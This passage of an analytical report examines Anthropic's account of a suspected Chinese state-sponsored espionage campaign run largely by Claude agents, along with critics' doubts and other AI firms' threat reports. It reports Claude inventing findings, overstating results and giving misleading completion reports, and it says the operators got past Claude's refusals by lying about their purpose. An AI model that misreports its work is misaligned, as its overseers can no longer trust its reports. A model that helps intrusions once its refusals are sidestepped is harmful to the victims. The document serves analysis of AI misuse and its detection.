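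The records may also have helped people outside the original group. Anthropic wrote that evidence "suggests" the group handed its access to additional teams for longer operations, after it had collected the intelligence it wanted. Anthropic did not describe the evidence, name the victims involved or say whether the other teams used AI.

If the handover happened, banning the Claude accounts would have ended Claude's part in the campaign without removing the intruders from the victims' networks. Other teams could have kept using hidden accounts and stolen passwords until the victims discovered the intrusion, perhaps with the help of Anthropic's notifications. Anthropic could not have observed this because it sees only how people use Claude, so its report covers the automated opening of the operation, and what happened later is unknown.

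### What Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic named no victims. It told The Wall Street Journal that the US government was not among the organisations breached, but would not comment on whether any part of the government had been targeted. In written testimony, Graham described the targets as belonging to "foreign governments and global companies", which suggests the group did not target US agencies, although he did not say so directly.

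US senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote to the National Cyber Director on 2 December to ask whether the group had targeted American agencies or contractors, when Anthropic had told the government, and which agencies were involved in the response. They requested answers by 9 January 2026. At the hearing two weeks later, Representative Dale Strong asked what visibility the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency had into such incidents, and Graham replied that he wasn't familiar with the specifics.

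Graham testified that the group chose Claude for its "advanced coding and agentic capabilities" but did not name the version either.

Anthropic said little about the vulnerabilities. One of its worked examples mentions a common type of web flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf, but the report names no affected products and gives no catalogue numbers, so a company reading it could not check whether its own systems had the same flaws. Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques, but the flaws themselves could still have been new, because an attacker can use a familiar technique on a flaw that nobody has reported. If the flaws were old and already had fixes, the campaign would mostly show how slowly organisations install them, whereas new flaws would show that Claude could find unknown weaknesses in real companies, which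 the tests of the time suggested it rarely could.

Anthropic published more detail about a Russian espionage case in its September 2026 report than it had about GTG-1002. It listed malware families and technical indicators, and wrote that its attribution was consistent with public reporting linking the actor to the known group Midnight Blizzard. In 2025 it had shared technical indicators for GTG-1002 only with authorities and selected partners, including other AI laboratories.

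### How many break-ins succeeded

The Wall Street Journal reported "as many as four" successful intrusions, the most precise public figure. If the group attacked 30 organisations, Anthropic could confirm break-ins at no more than about 13 percent of them.

Graham was less precise but more explicit about failure, writing that "a majority of these infiltration attempts failed". That makes it less likely that many other attempts succeeded that Anthropic could not confirm, though a majority could be as few as 16 of the 30. He did not say how many failed or why.

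Anthropic wrote in November that Claude had obtained access to "major technology corporations and government agencies". If the plurals are literal, the group breached at least two of each, which would account for all four intrusions and leave none among the banks and chemical manufacturers it also targeted. But Anthropic may have used the plurals loosely, and it described only one victim, a technology company, in any detail.

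Other accounts exaggerated the result. CyberScoop wrote that the group had used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations", which counts every target as breached. At the hearing, Magaziner called the campaign the first AI-powered attack "against U.S. organizations", although Anthropic had said only that the targets were in multiple countries. Using the figure of 30 to compare the campaign with a benchmark would count attempts as successes, which benchmarks don't do.

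### The corrected speed

On 14 November, Anthropic corrected the announced speed from thousands of requests per second to several per second. Sending 5,000 requests would take a few seconds at most at the speed first announced, but about 28 minutes at three per second.

The full report, as first published, did not contain the error. It referred to thousands of requests at "multiple operations per second", so the mistake probably arose when someone condensed the report for general readers. But the report's summary also described the request rates as "physically impossible", and that phrase remained after the correction. Hassan and Ernst quoted it in their letter more than two weeks later.

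The corrected speed of several requests a second is still too fast for a person at a keyboard, so it shows that the group automated its work. It does not show how much of the thinking Claude did, because an ordinary script can work much faster. The campaign also had many agents working at the same time. If ten were running, three requests a second would mean that each made one about every three seconds.

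### The attribution to China

Anthropic's November report attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group without explaining why. Klein later told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that the targets matched the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham later told Congress that they also took lunch breaks, and that the technical evidence came from the network they had used to reach Claude while hiding their location.

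The technical evidence may be the strongest part of the case, but Anthropic has kept it private. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose. The attackers' working hours are weak evidence, since several other countries share China's time zone and a careful impostor could work the same hours.

Neither Klein nor Graham named the holiday the operators paused for. China's long autumn break begins on 1 October, by which time Anthropic should have finished its ten days of banning accounts. Either the operators paused for another occasion, or Anthropic saw activity outside the period it has described.

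Anthropic's wording of the attribution has also varied. The first version of the full report stated it as fact, while the announcement published the same day gave it "high confidence". Graham told Congress that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored the group, but he gave no evidence for naming the party specifically and may have meant the Chinese state. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored" and did not name a country in that passage. The company may have become less certain, or it may just have been wording things more cautiously, since it used the same phrase for other government-linked groups in the report.

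A spokesman for the Chinese Embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex. He accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander" China, and said China opposes and cracks down on all cyberattacks. In the quoted remarks, he did not address Anthropic's evidence, most of which was unpublished at that point.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would more naturally have built something in-house than used an American service whose owner was likely to notice. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington.

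Graham gave Congress a simpler explanation, that the group used Claude because American models were the best available. He credited that lead to US limits on China's access to advanced chips and urged Congress to keep them, so his explanation also supported a policy Anthropic wanted. But it fits the operators' behaviour better than Saade's does, because they hid their location, spread their work over many accounts and lied about its purpose, which people usually do to avoid being noticed.

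## How much of the espionage campaign was autonomous

Anthropic's most quoted claim about the espionage campaign is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Anthropic does not specify in its published accounts what it counted to get that percentage. The human share of the same attack can be about 1 percent or more than half, depending on whether one counts hours, steps or decisions, and whether one includes building the attackers' software.

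### Where the figure came from

In its November report, Anthropic based the figure on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns", meaning how fast requests reached Claude, how many there were and how they were spread over time. It put the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort" but did not explain how it converted requests into effort.

The speed of the requests shows that software sent most of them, but not how people and Claude divided the work. The group's framework wrote new requests based on Claude's earlier answers, so a message in Anthropic's records could have come from a person or from the framework. Anthropic presumably had to tell them apart by their timing. The campaign ran for weeks, but its busiest period may have been short, since a few thousand requests at several per second take less than half an hour.

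Anthropic also noted that Claude took in far more data than it produced, and treated this as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a person. But a summary for a human reader is also much shorter than the material it covers, so the imbalance fits either explanation.

If the estimate is wrong, it probably understates the human share. Anthropic sees only the use of Claude, so its records would not show an operator discussing targets with superiors, writing the framework on another machine or trying a password by hand.

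Anthropic has also described the total in several ways. Logan Graham used two more in his congressional testimony, which the House Committee on Homeland Security published.

| Where the claim appears | What AI did 80 to 90 percent of |
|---|---|
| Summary of the full report | "tactical operations" |
| Main text of the full report | "all tactical work" |
| Announcement for general readers | "the campaign" |
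| Graham's written testimony | "campaign tasks" |
| Graham's spoken testimony | "the work that previously required humans to do" |

Claude's share of the work depends on what is being counted. "The campaign" would normally include choosing the targets and building the framework, which "tactical work" would exclude. "Work that previously required humans" leaves out the scanning that hackers' tools already automated. A count of "tasks" depends on how finely the work is divided. The framework gave Claude many small jobs, and splitting them further would have raised Claude's share without changing what it did.

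Other accounts also changed the claim. LaCasse wrote in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, a report on the hearing, that agents could automate 80 to 90 percent of the human tasks in an effective cyberattack, which turns an estimate about one campaign into a general rule. Rob T. Lee wrote in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that people intervened only four to six times "during the entire campaign". Anthropic had given that number per hacking campaign, and the group had roughly 30 targets.

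### Counting hours, steps and decisions

The November report gives times for two examples, a break-in and a database search, which allow a rough check of how autonomous the campaign was. If the operator spends *h* minutes and Claude spends *a* minutes, the human share of the time is *h* / (*h* + *a*).

| | Finding and using a flaw | Searching a database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's time | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 6 hours |
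| Operator's time | 2 to 10 minutes | 5 to 20 minutes |
| Lowest human share | 2 / (2 + 240) = 0.8% | 5 / (5 + 360) = 1.4% |
| Highest human share | 10 / (10 + 60) = 14.3% | 20 / (20 + 120) = 14.3% |
| Steps listed for Claude | 14 | 9 |
| Steps listed for the operator | 2 | 2 |
| Human share of the steps | 12.5% | 18.2% |

Measured by time, people did about 1 to 14 percent of the work. The ends of that range are unlikely, because they pair the quickest review with Claude's longest run, or the slowest review with its shortest. If longer runs produced more for the operator to read, the human share is between 3 and 5 percent in both examples. That is well below Anthropic's figure of 10 to 20 percent, so the company either measured something other than time or knew of human work that the examples leave out.

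The share of steps matches the published figure much better. Claude carries out 14 of the 16 steps in one example (about 88 percent) and 9 of the 11 in the other (about 82 percent). This may be a coincidence. Anthropic did not say that it counted steps, and whoever wrote the lists decided how finely to divide the work. Creating a hidden account for later access and writing a summary each count as one step.

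Time is also a flawed measure of autonomy. Claude's hours presumably include waiting for scanners and databases to respond. A faster model would also account for a smaller share of the time while doing the same work. If Claude had finished the first example in half an hour and the operator had still taken ten minutes, the human share would have risen to 25 percent, although the operator would have done no more work.

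Counting decisions makes the campaign look less autonomous. People made the decision at all four to six of Anthropic's decision points, because Anthropic counted only the points where a person decided. Claude made many smaller choices, such as which stolen password to try on which system, but nobody has published a count of those. An operator does very little work to type a one-word approval, but the framework would not have moved on to the break-in without it.

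It's also unclear how often people checked Claude's work. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that Claude sent the operator a list of the systems it had found and did not start testing them until a person had reviewed the list. In the report's first example, Claude goes straight from scanning to writing and testing an exploit, and the operator appears only afterward. If Klein described the usual procedure, the example leaves out at least one review, and the operator spent more time than the table shows. CyberScoop found at least four human checks in Anthropic's diagram of the attack, which is close to the published four to six.

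### Including the work of building the framework

None of these counts includes the work of building the framework, which according to Klein took the most human effort. Anthropic has not said how long the framework took to build.

Suppose, for example, that one programmer spent four 40-hour weeks on the framework, and Claude then carried out both of Anthropic's examples once against each of 30 targets. Claude would have run for 90 to 300 hours, while the operators would have worked for 3.5 to 15 hours and the programmer for 160. People would have contributed 35 to 66 percent of the total time. People's true share would be higher on these assumptions, because most of the real attacks failed and would have taken Claude less time.

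If the group reused the same software against 300 targets, the same 160 hours of programming would bring the human share down to between 6 and 26 percent. A criminal who downloads a finished framework spends almost no time building it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that publicly available frameworks reproduced much of what the espionage group had built. So the objection that people did the hard part is a good one for this campaign but weaker for later ones.

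Sources label the campaign differently, but all the labels fit an agent that worked for hours by itself between human approvals, using software that people had built for it. Graham called the campaign "largely autonomous". The House Committee on Homeland Security called it "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, accepted the 80 to 90 percent figure but described the agent as "semi-autonomous" in *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*. Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

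### Objections that later evidence has mostly answered

Security researchers began criticising the report within a day of its publication. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, which relays his remarks from Ars Technica, he asked why the models gave attackers 90 percent of what they wanted while everyone else got flattery, obstruction and invented answers.

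The 80 to 90 percent figure is the share of the work the model did, not its success rate. The attackers broke into at most four of roughly 30 targets. They had to deal with invented answers, by Anthropic's account, and they got around the model's refusals by lying about their purpose. They had also built software to keep the model on course, which most people who try a chatbot on a security problem have not done.

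Some legitimate users were also getting strong results from AI. CyberScoop noted that earlier in 2025 an AI tool from the start-up XBOW had topped the rankings at companies that pay outsiders to find flaws. At the December hearing, Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, cited new Stanford research in which an autonomous agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network. These examples make Anthropic's account more plausible, though finding flaws is only one part of an intrusion.

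Tentler was right that such results were unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54 of them, or 6.5 percent, had used Claude to move through a victim's network, as the espionage group did.

Other researchers objected that agents could not yet complete many-step tasks without human input, according to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during testing without human direction, and RMIT University's *Anthropic’s Claude hacks outside companies* reports that OpenAI's agents had gained access to four organisations' systems. The Hugging Face intrusion answers the general objection, but it happened ten months later with newer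 models, so it does not show how much Claude did in September 2025.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, argued that the report described nothing new, only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. Anthropic had largely conceded this in its report and in Graham's testimony. Guru and colleagues later counted 30 techniques in the group's activity, spread over 13 of the 14 tactics then in MITRE's catalogue. The median banned account used 16 techniques, but dozens of actors that the researchers rated medium risk used about as many as the group.

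The remaining dispute is whether it matters that an AI agent linked the familiar techniques together. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, thought it did. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, he said that the attacks themselves were trivial but that the AI had largely driven their coordination, which people who dismissed the simple techniques were missing. Toby Lewis of the security company Darktrace, quoted in Enterprise Security Tech, was more restrained. He called the AI "a smart coordinator for standard offensive tools", which lets attackers give orders in plain language instead of writing scripts.

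Later events support Wilkes and Lewis, though the evidence comes from Anthropic itself. The company wrote in 2026 that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same way of working, which they would have had little reason to do if it saved them nothing. Guru and colleagues gave the espionage group the maximum risk score of 100 and attributed this to how it had chained its techniques together. The score isn't independent support, because it partly reflects Anthropic's assessment of how much the model contributed, which is the point in dispute.

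Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the whole thing "a marketing stunt". Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it catches people who misuse them. It has also overstated its models' abilities before. The Stack, a technology news site, recalled that in 2024 the company's security chief claimed an earlier model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. Sean Heelan, an outside researcher, then pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix in the example given.

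However, Anthropic probably did not invent the campaign. Graham repeated the main claims to Congress under oath, and the account includes details that make Claude and the company look bad, such as Claude's false reports of success and how easily the operators got past its refusals. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science at Manchester Metropolitan University, told Live Science that he found the correction of false findings and the small number of successful break-ins believable, although he thought the degree of autonomy was probably overstated.

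On 8 October 2025, over a month before Anthropic's report, the security firm Volexity had also assessed with high confidence that a China-linked group it tracks as UTA0388 was using language models. The Stack reports that Volexity based this judgement on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on decisions that made no sense. Volexity described models assisting an operation, so its finding supports Anthropic's account of who uses AI more than its claim about autonomy. A milder version of Card's criticism still holds, namely that Anthropic presented a real case in the most dramatic way it could.

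### Doubts that still stand

Critics most often complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations recognise the same attacker. Beaumont wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". A consultant who goes by Kostas T summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". An offensive security specialist known as djnn said such a report would normally include the internet domains and files linked to the attack, the tools involved and a breakdown of techniques by MITRE's categories. Without these, djnn argued, hardly any of the information could be verified.

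Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with partners that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. Those partners could have used the indicators to look for the same attackers, but a bank or ministry without such an agreement could not, and outside researchers have nothing to check. The Stack pointed out that Volexity had published indicators for its own case a month earlier.

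Anthropic has since changed its practice, and its September 2026 report lists indicators for several cases, such as the internet addresses that attackers used. The report also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. But it covers activity from December 2025 onwards, so it adds nothing about the espionage group. Publishing indicators in 2026 makes it harder to explain why Anthropic withheld indicators in 2025, unless it had a reason specific to that case, and Klein did not give one. Guru and colleagues supplied some of the breakdown by technique that djnn had asked for, giving a total and a few examples.

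Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that readers still did not know how often people had to intervene or how reliable Claude's results were. They also did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which could have been done as well with standard tools. Anthropic has answered only the question about human intervention, with its estimate of four to six decisions. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90 percent figure hard to believe. She told Live Science that linking complex stages of an attack without a person checking them remains difficult, and that existing software and scripts might have been similarly efficient.

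Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, questioned Anthropic's motives. He told US Senator Chris Murphy, who had commented on the case, that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. He meant that Anthropic was frightening politicians with dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had made much the same accusation in October, before Anthropic disclosed the campaign. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reported that Anthropic had not replied to LeCun.

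The case is an odd one to use against open-source models, because the attackers used a closed commercial product, and Anthropic could detect them only because their requests passed through its systems. In his opening statement to Congress, Graham asked for government testing of models, more sharing of threat information, and help for defenders. None of these would ban open models, although small developers could find a legal testing requirement harder to meet. He also supported limits on China's access to chips, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. LeCun had interests too, since Meta had released open models. Nobody can determine Anthropic's motives from the published record, and they do not determine whether its estimate is right, but they are a good reason to want independent confirmation.

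The experts who took Anthropic's side were working from Anthropic's account, so they did not independently confirm it. Lee argued that the early stages of the attack took place inside the AI system, where the targets' security teams could not see them. That is true of the research and planning, but in Anthropic's own example Claude also scanned the target's systems and tested an exploit against them, which a target could have noticed. Lee also repeated the figure of thousands of requests per second more than a month after Anthropic had corrected it. The IAPS memo described the targets as "well-defended" but also said the operation exploited existing gaps such as unpatched systems or default passwords. Anthropic had published too little about the targets' defences to support either description.

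Anthropic could resolve much of the remaining doubt without naming a victim by publishing how many tasks it counted, how it decided which requests came from people, and how the 80 to 90 percent figure varied between successful and failed attacks.

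## Fabricated findings and other errors by the agents

Anthropic wrote in its November 2025 report that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the espionage campaign, so the number of tasks it carried out does not show whether its results were true. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

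Anthropic gave no numbers, so "frequently" could mean one claim in ten or one in two. Its account of the six phases doesn't mention false results. In that account, Claude tests the stolen passwords itself and works out which services each one opens. But Claude also reported passwords that did not work, so it must sometimes have skipped the test or misread the result.

In Anthropic's examples, the operators spend a few minutes on each review, which is enough time to read a summary but probably not to confirm each finding by hand. They may have used scripts, or checked results outside Claude where Anthropic could not see them.

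*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* overstates Anthropic's admission when it says the company believes Claude may well have invented the information it supposedly stole. Anthropic did not write that, and it says its investigation validated a handful of intrusions. It has not explained how it validated them or how much of the stolen material it checked.

### Why puzzle scores hide false claims

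A program checks the answers in a CTF, and there is usually no penalty for submitting an invented flag. Under the 30-try rule in Anthropic's system cards, a model could submit 29 invented flags and still get full credit for one correct flag. Solve rates therefore don't measure how often a model claimed a wrong answer was right.

An intruder has no scoring program to check the agent's findings, so someone has to spend time on each false lead. Trying a password that doesn't work also leaves a record in the victim's logs.

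Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, criticise benchmarks with a single predefined goal for similar reasons. They propose scoring each reported finding instead, and measuring precision (the share of reported findings that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws that the agent reports). An agent that reports the same flaw five times gets credit only once. But nobody knows every flaw in a realistic system, so a finding missing from the evaluators' list may be false or new. Conde and colleagues recommend that experts regularly review the unmatched findings and update the list.

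### Studies that counted false claims

The closest test to the campaigns is the Stanford study that Michael Coates cited to Congress, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). In it, AI agents and ten professionals tested the security of a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Some of the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, which was commercially available during the espionage campaign.

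| Who searched the network | Findings submitted | Share that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent, with several models | 11 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% |
| Ten human professionals, combined | 71 | 97% |

About two-thirds of the agents' 41 submissions were valid. Eight of the ten professionals submitted nothing invalid. The samples are so small that one more valid finding would change any agent's valid share by 9 to 20 percentage points. ARTEMIS included a module that tried to reproduce each finding before submitting it, so its figures cover only findings that passed an automatic check. The study's scoring formula does not deduct points for false reports, which helped ARTEMIS with GPT-5 outscore half the professionals even though nearly half its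 findings were invalid.

One of the errors resembles what Anthropic described. ARTEMIS tried default passwords, received a web response that normally means success, and reported that it had logged in, but the server had sent it back to the login page. The agent ran a real test but misread the result, which a person looking at the screen would have understood immediately.

One remedy is to require evidence for findings. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes an attack system, tested on a practice network, that had to attach raw tool output to its findings. The evidence was complete for 89 percent of them, and the system downgraded six that the model had claimed without running any tool. Such a rule catches invented findings, but it would not have caught ARTEMIS's failed login, where the agent misread genuine output.

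Agents can also dismiss a real vulnerability. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models in a total of 450 runs against a deliberately vulnerable web shop. In half of the runs, software between the agent and the shop altered some of the shop's responses but left another way to establish the truth. In one task, the altered response made a successful attack look like a failure. The agents took a median of 14 extra actions, but no model recovered enough evidence to support a report of the flaw. In another task, the agents could recover the missing evidence by logging in again, and they used it correctly in the final report in 44 of the 45 runs where they obtained it.

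Agents also overstate how thorough they have been. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026), which covers more than security work, found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9 percent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 percent of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. An intruder who asks an agent to go through a stolen archive faces the same problem and has no quick way to notice an unopened file.

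### What checking costs

False claims take up an attacker's time. Suppose an agent reports 50 stolen credentials (username and password pairs), and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 100 minutes, however many work, so the time spent per working credential is two minutes divided by the fraction that work.

| Share that work | Working credentials | Checking time per working credential | Failed logins per working credential |
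|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 2 / 0.3 = 6.7 minutes | 35 / 15 = 2.3 |
| 90% | 45 | 2 / 0.9 = 2.2 minutes | 5 / 45 = 0.1 |

The less accurate agent takes three times as long but causes 21 times as many failed logins per working credential. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed may care more about the failed logins.

A program can check a password in about a second, so the difference in time is trivial, although wrong passwords still cause failed logins. No program can judge as easily whether a stolen document is valuable. If the 50 items were documents that each took 20 minutes to read, finding each valuable one would take an average of 67 minutes at 30 percent accuracy. Claude's "discoveries" of public information fall between these two cases, because a search can show that something is already public, but someone has to suspect it first.

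The attacker could ask a second agent to judge the findings, but that agent makes errors too. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested agents that sort real flaws from false alarms in the output of code-scanning tools. The best combination, which used Claude Sonnet 4, wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22 percent. It missed fewer than 3 percent of the classic flaws that let an outsider insert commands into a program or database, but at least 77 percent of the cases of weak encryption and weak hashing (a way of scrambling stored passwords). In cases like those, the agent may have treated a real weakness as only a breach of good practice, or assumed the code had a protection that it lacked.

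### Newer models still overrate what they find

Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, seldom invents flaws in source code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for finding flaws in important software, reviewers mostly from outside security firms checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 percent of the findings to be real, but only 62.4 percent to be high or critical.

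Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program installed in billions of devices. His post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) describes a report in which the AI model Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, his team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives that described limitations already covered in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty other bugs with barely any false positives, so the model was much more reliable at finding faults than at judging which ones were security problems.

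Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public list of findings for the programme. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, the share rated high or critical was 91.5 percent for Claude and 51.3 percent for the maintainers. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90 percent of findings were real, because the list contained 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and only 202 that maintainers had fixed.

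The list does not yet show whether Anthropic's figure is too high. Withdrawn and duplicate findings make up 55 percent of the entries that had reached an outcome, but only 9 percent of all 2,736 entries, most of which were still waiting for a maintainer. A withdrawal can happen faster than a repair, and a duplicate can be a real flaw that someone else reported first. The evidence that Claude exaggerates severity is much stronger, because Anthropic's own reviewers also found that it does.

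These figures come from reading source code, often followed by careful re-checking, so they do not measure how often an agent misreports a password during an intrusion.

### Traces of error in other intrusions

Investigators outside the AI companies have found mistakes of this kind in victims' records. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack on an organisation's Amazon cloud account on 28 November 2025. The intruder tried to enter accounts outside the victim's organisation, including two whose numbers were digits in ascending and descending order. One of the intruder's scripts also referred to a nonexistent code repository under Anthropic's name.

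Brucato and Clark, of the cloud security company Sysdig, took both as signs that a language model had helped. The account numbers are weak evidence, because a person might leave placeholder numbers in a script by accident. The missing repository is somewhat better evidence. The researchers also pointed to the speed and style of the code.

Despite the mistakes, the intruder gained administrator access in under ten minutes, and the script was written to continue if the download failed. The mistakes did help investigators recognize the use of AI, as senseless decisions had helped Volexity. This makes such cases a biased sample, because an AI-run intrusion with few odd errors is easier to mistake for human work.

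### Re-testing in later operations

By 2026, several groups had built checks into their software. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation that re-tested its agents' findings to confirm they gave working access before adding them to a report. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters tested stolen credentials before using or reselling them. A Chinese-speaking espionage group told its agents to require evidence and tested attack code on its own copies of the targeted products. A lone hacktivist used agents to vet findings from different AI models.

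Most of these checks cover errors that can be tested automatically. They suggest that the operators did not trust an agent's first answer but no longer needed a person to check every one. Anthropic did not publish how many findings failed the re-tests. It reported that one of the espionage group's workflows produced more than a dozen "possible" previously unknown flaws in a month, which leaves open how many were real.

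Anthropic described fabrication as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks in 2025, but it is no longer such an obstacle to breaking in. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without human direction, and GPT-6 Astra later solved AISI's defended range. These results don't show that agents have stopped making things up, but an invented password fails at the next login, and an agent that notices the failure can look for another. The greater obstacle may always have been failure to recover from simple errors, a weakness the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted. False claims may have done lasting damage mainly when the agent did not notice them.

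Errors still matter more on a monitored network than on AISI's unmonitored range, because each failed attempt risks detection. They also matter in the last stage of espionage. If an agent misdescribes a stolen document, or claims to have read an archive that it only sampled, no later step will fail and expose the error, and a government may act on the result. Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in reviewing results in 2026. It described this review as one of the decisions that matter most to attackers, so they may keep it for themselves even when they trust the agent.

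## What AI companies saw across their platforms

In its August 2025 report, which also covered the extortion case, Anthropic said that attackers now had AI performing sophisticated attacks, "not just advising on how to carry them out". It suggested that its cases probably reflected how people misused every leading model. If that was right, other AI companies should have seen something similar. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft also reported on attackers' use of AI in 2025, but most of what they published was less alarming.

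### What each company concluded

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), published in January, examined how government-backed hacking groups had used the company's chatbot, Gemini. Google updated it in November with *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), named after its Threat Intelligence Group. OpenAI published reports titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) in June and October, both describing cases in which it had banned ChatGPT accounts. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) summarises the company's yearly security threat report.

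| Company and month | What it examined | Its judgement of AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| Google, January | Known government-backed groups using the Gemini web app | "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be" |
| OpenAI, June | Ten cases of misuse, two of them hacking | China-linked hackers gained no "novel capabilities" beyond what public sources offer |
| Anthropic, August | Selected cases of misuse of Claude | AI models "are themselves being used to perform sophisticated cyberattacks" |
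| OpenAI, October | Cases of misuse, three of them hacking | "no evidence of new tactics" |
| Microsoft, October | Security threats from July 2024 onwards | AI has "further added to this trend" of automated, off-the-shelf crime |
| Google, November | Malware from any source, and use of Gemini | Attackers "are deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations" |

Google's January report distinguished between attackers who ask a language model for help, such as code or a fraudulent email, and attackers who instruct an AI agent to do something harmful itself. The overwhelming majority of what Google saw was the first kind. Chinese groups, for example, used Gemini much as an IT administrator would, to fix and automate routine tasks. Google thought that such help let attackers work faster and at higher volume but didn't give them breakthrough abilities.

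OpenAI's October report similarly found that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. OpenAI wrote when announcing the report that they "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". The espionage group that Anthropic had detected a few weeks earlier was an exception, because it had built its attack framework around Claude.

Microsoft's summary describes AI as adding to a criminal economy that was already growing through automation and ready-made tools. The trade press was more dramatic, with Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily* describing autonomous malware that adapts in real time to evade security systems. But a later Microsoft post, *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface*, states that there is "typically a human-in-the-loop still powering these attacks",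 and that fully autonomous AI is not running campaigns.

### Google's change of tone in November

Google's November judgement sounds closest to Anthropic's, but it is about malware with AI features. Google had found five families of such malware. Two were experimental, and attackers had used the other three in real operations.

The AI did little in those three. One contains text meant to mislead security tools that rely on language models. Another steals programmers' login tokens, then uses any AI programs already installed on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. The third, which the Russian state group APT28 used against Ukraine, prompts an open-weight model to write commands that gather system information and copy documents. Its prompts are fixed, so a programmer could have written the commands into the malware directly. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware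 query a language model in live operations, so the design is new, but that does not show that the malware could do more damage than ordinary malware.

Google was also less certain than its summary suggests. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware. The November report repeated January's finding that state-backed groups using Gemini gained productivity but no novel capabilities. Google still described "productivity gains" in its update for the last quarter of 2025, after Anthropic had published the espionage case.

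### The adviser in the Vietnam case

Anthropic's August report also describes a case similar to those in Google's and OpenAI's reports. A Chinese attacker used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese critical infrastructure. Claude helped write scanning tools, improve password attacks, interpret reconnaissance results and plan how to move through networks. Anthropic found that Claude had helped with 12 of the 14 tactics then in MITRE ATT&CK.

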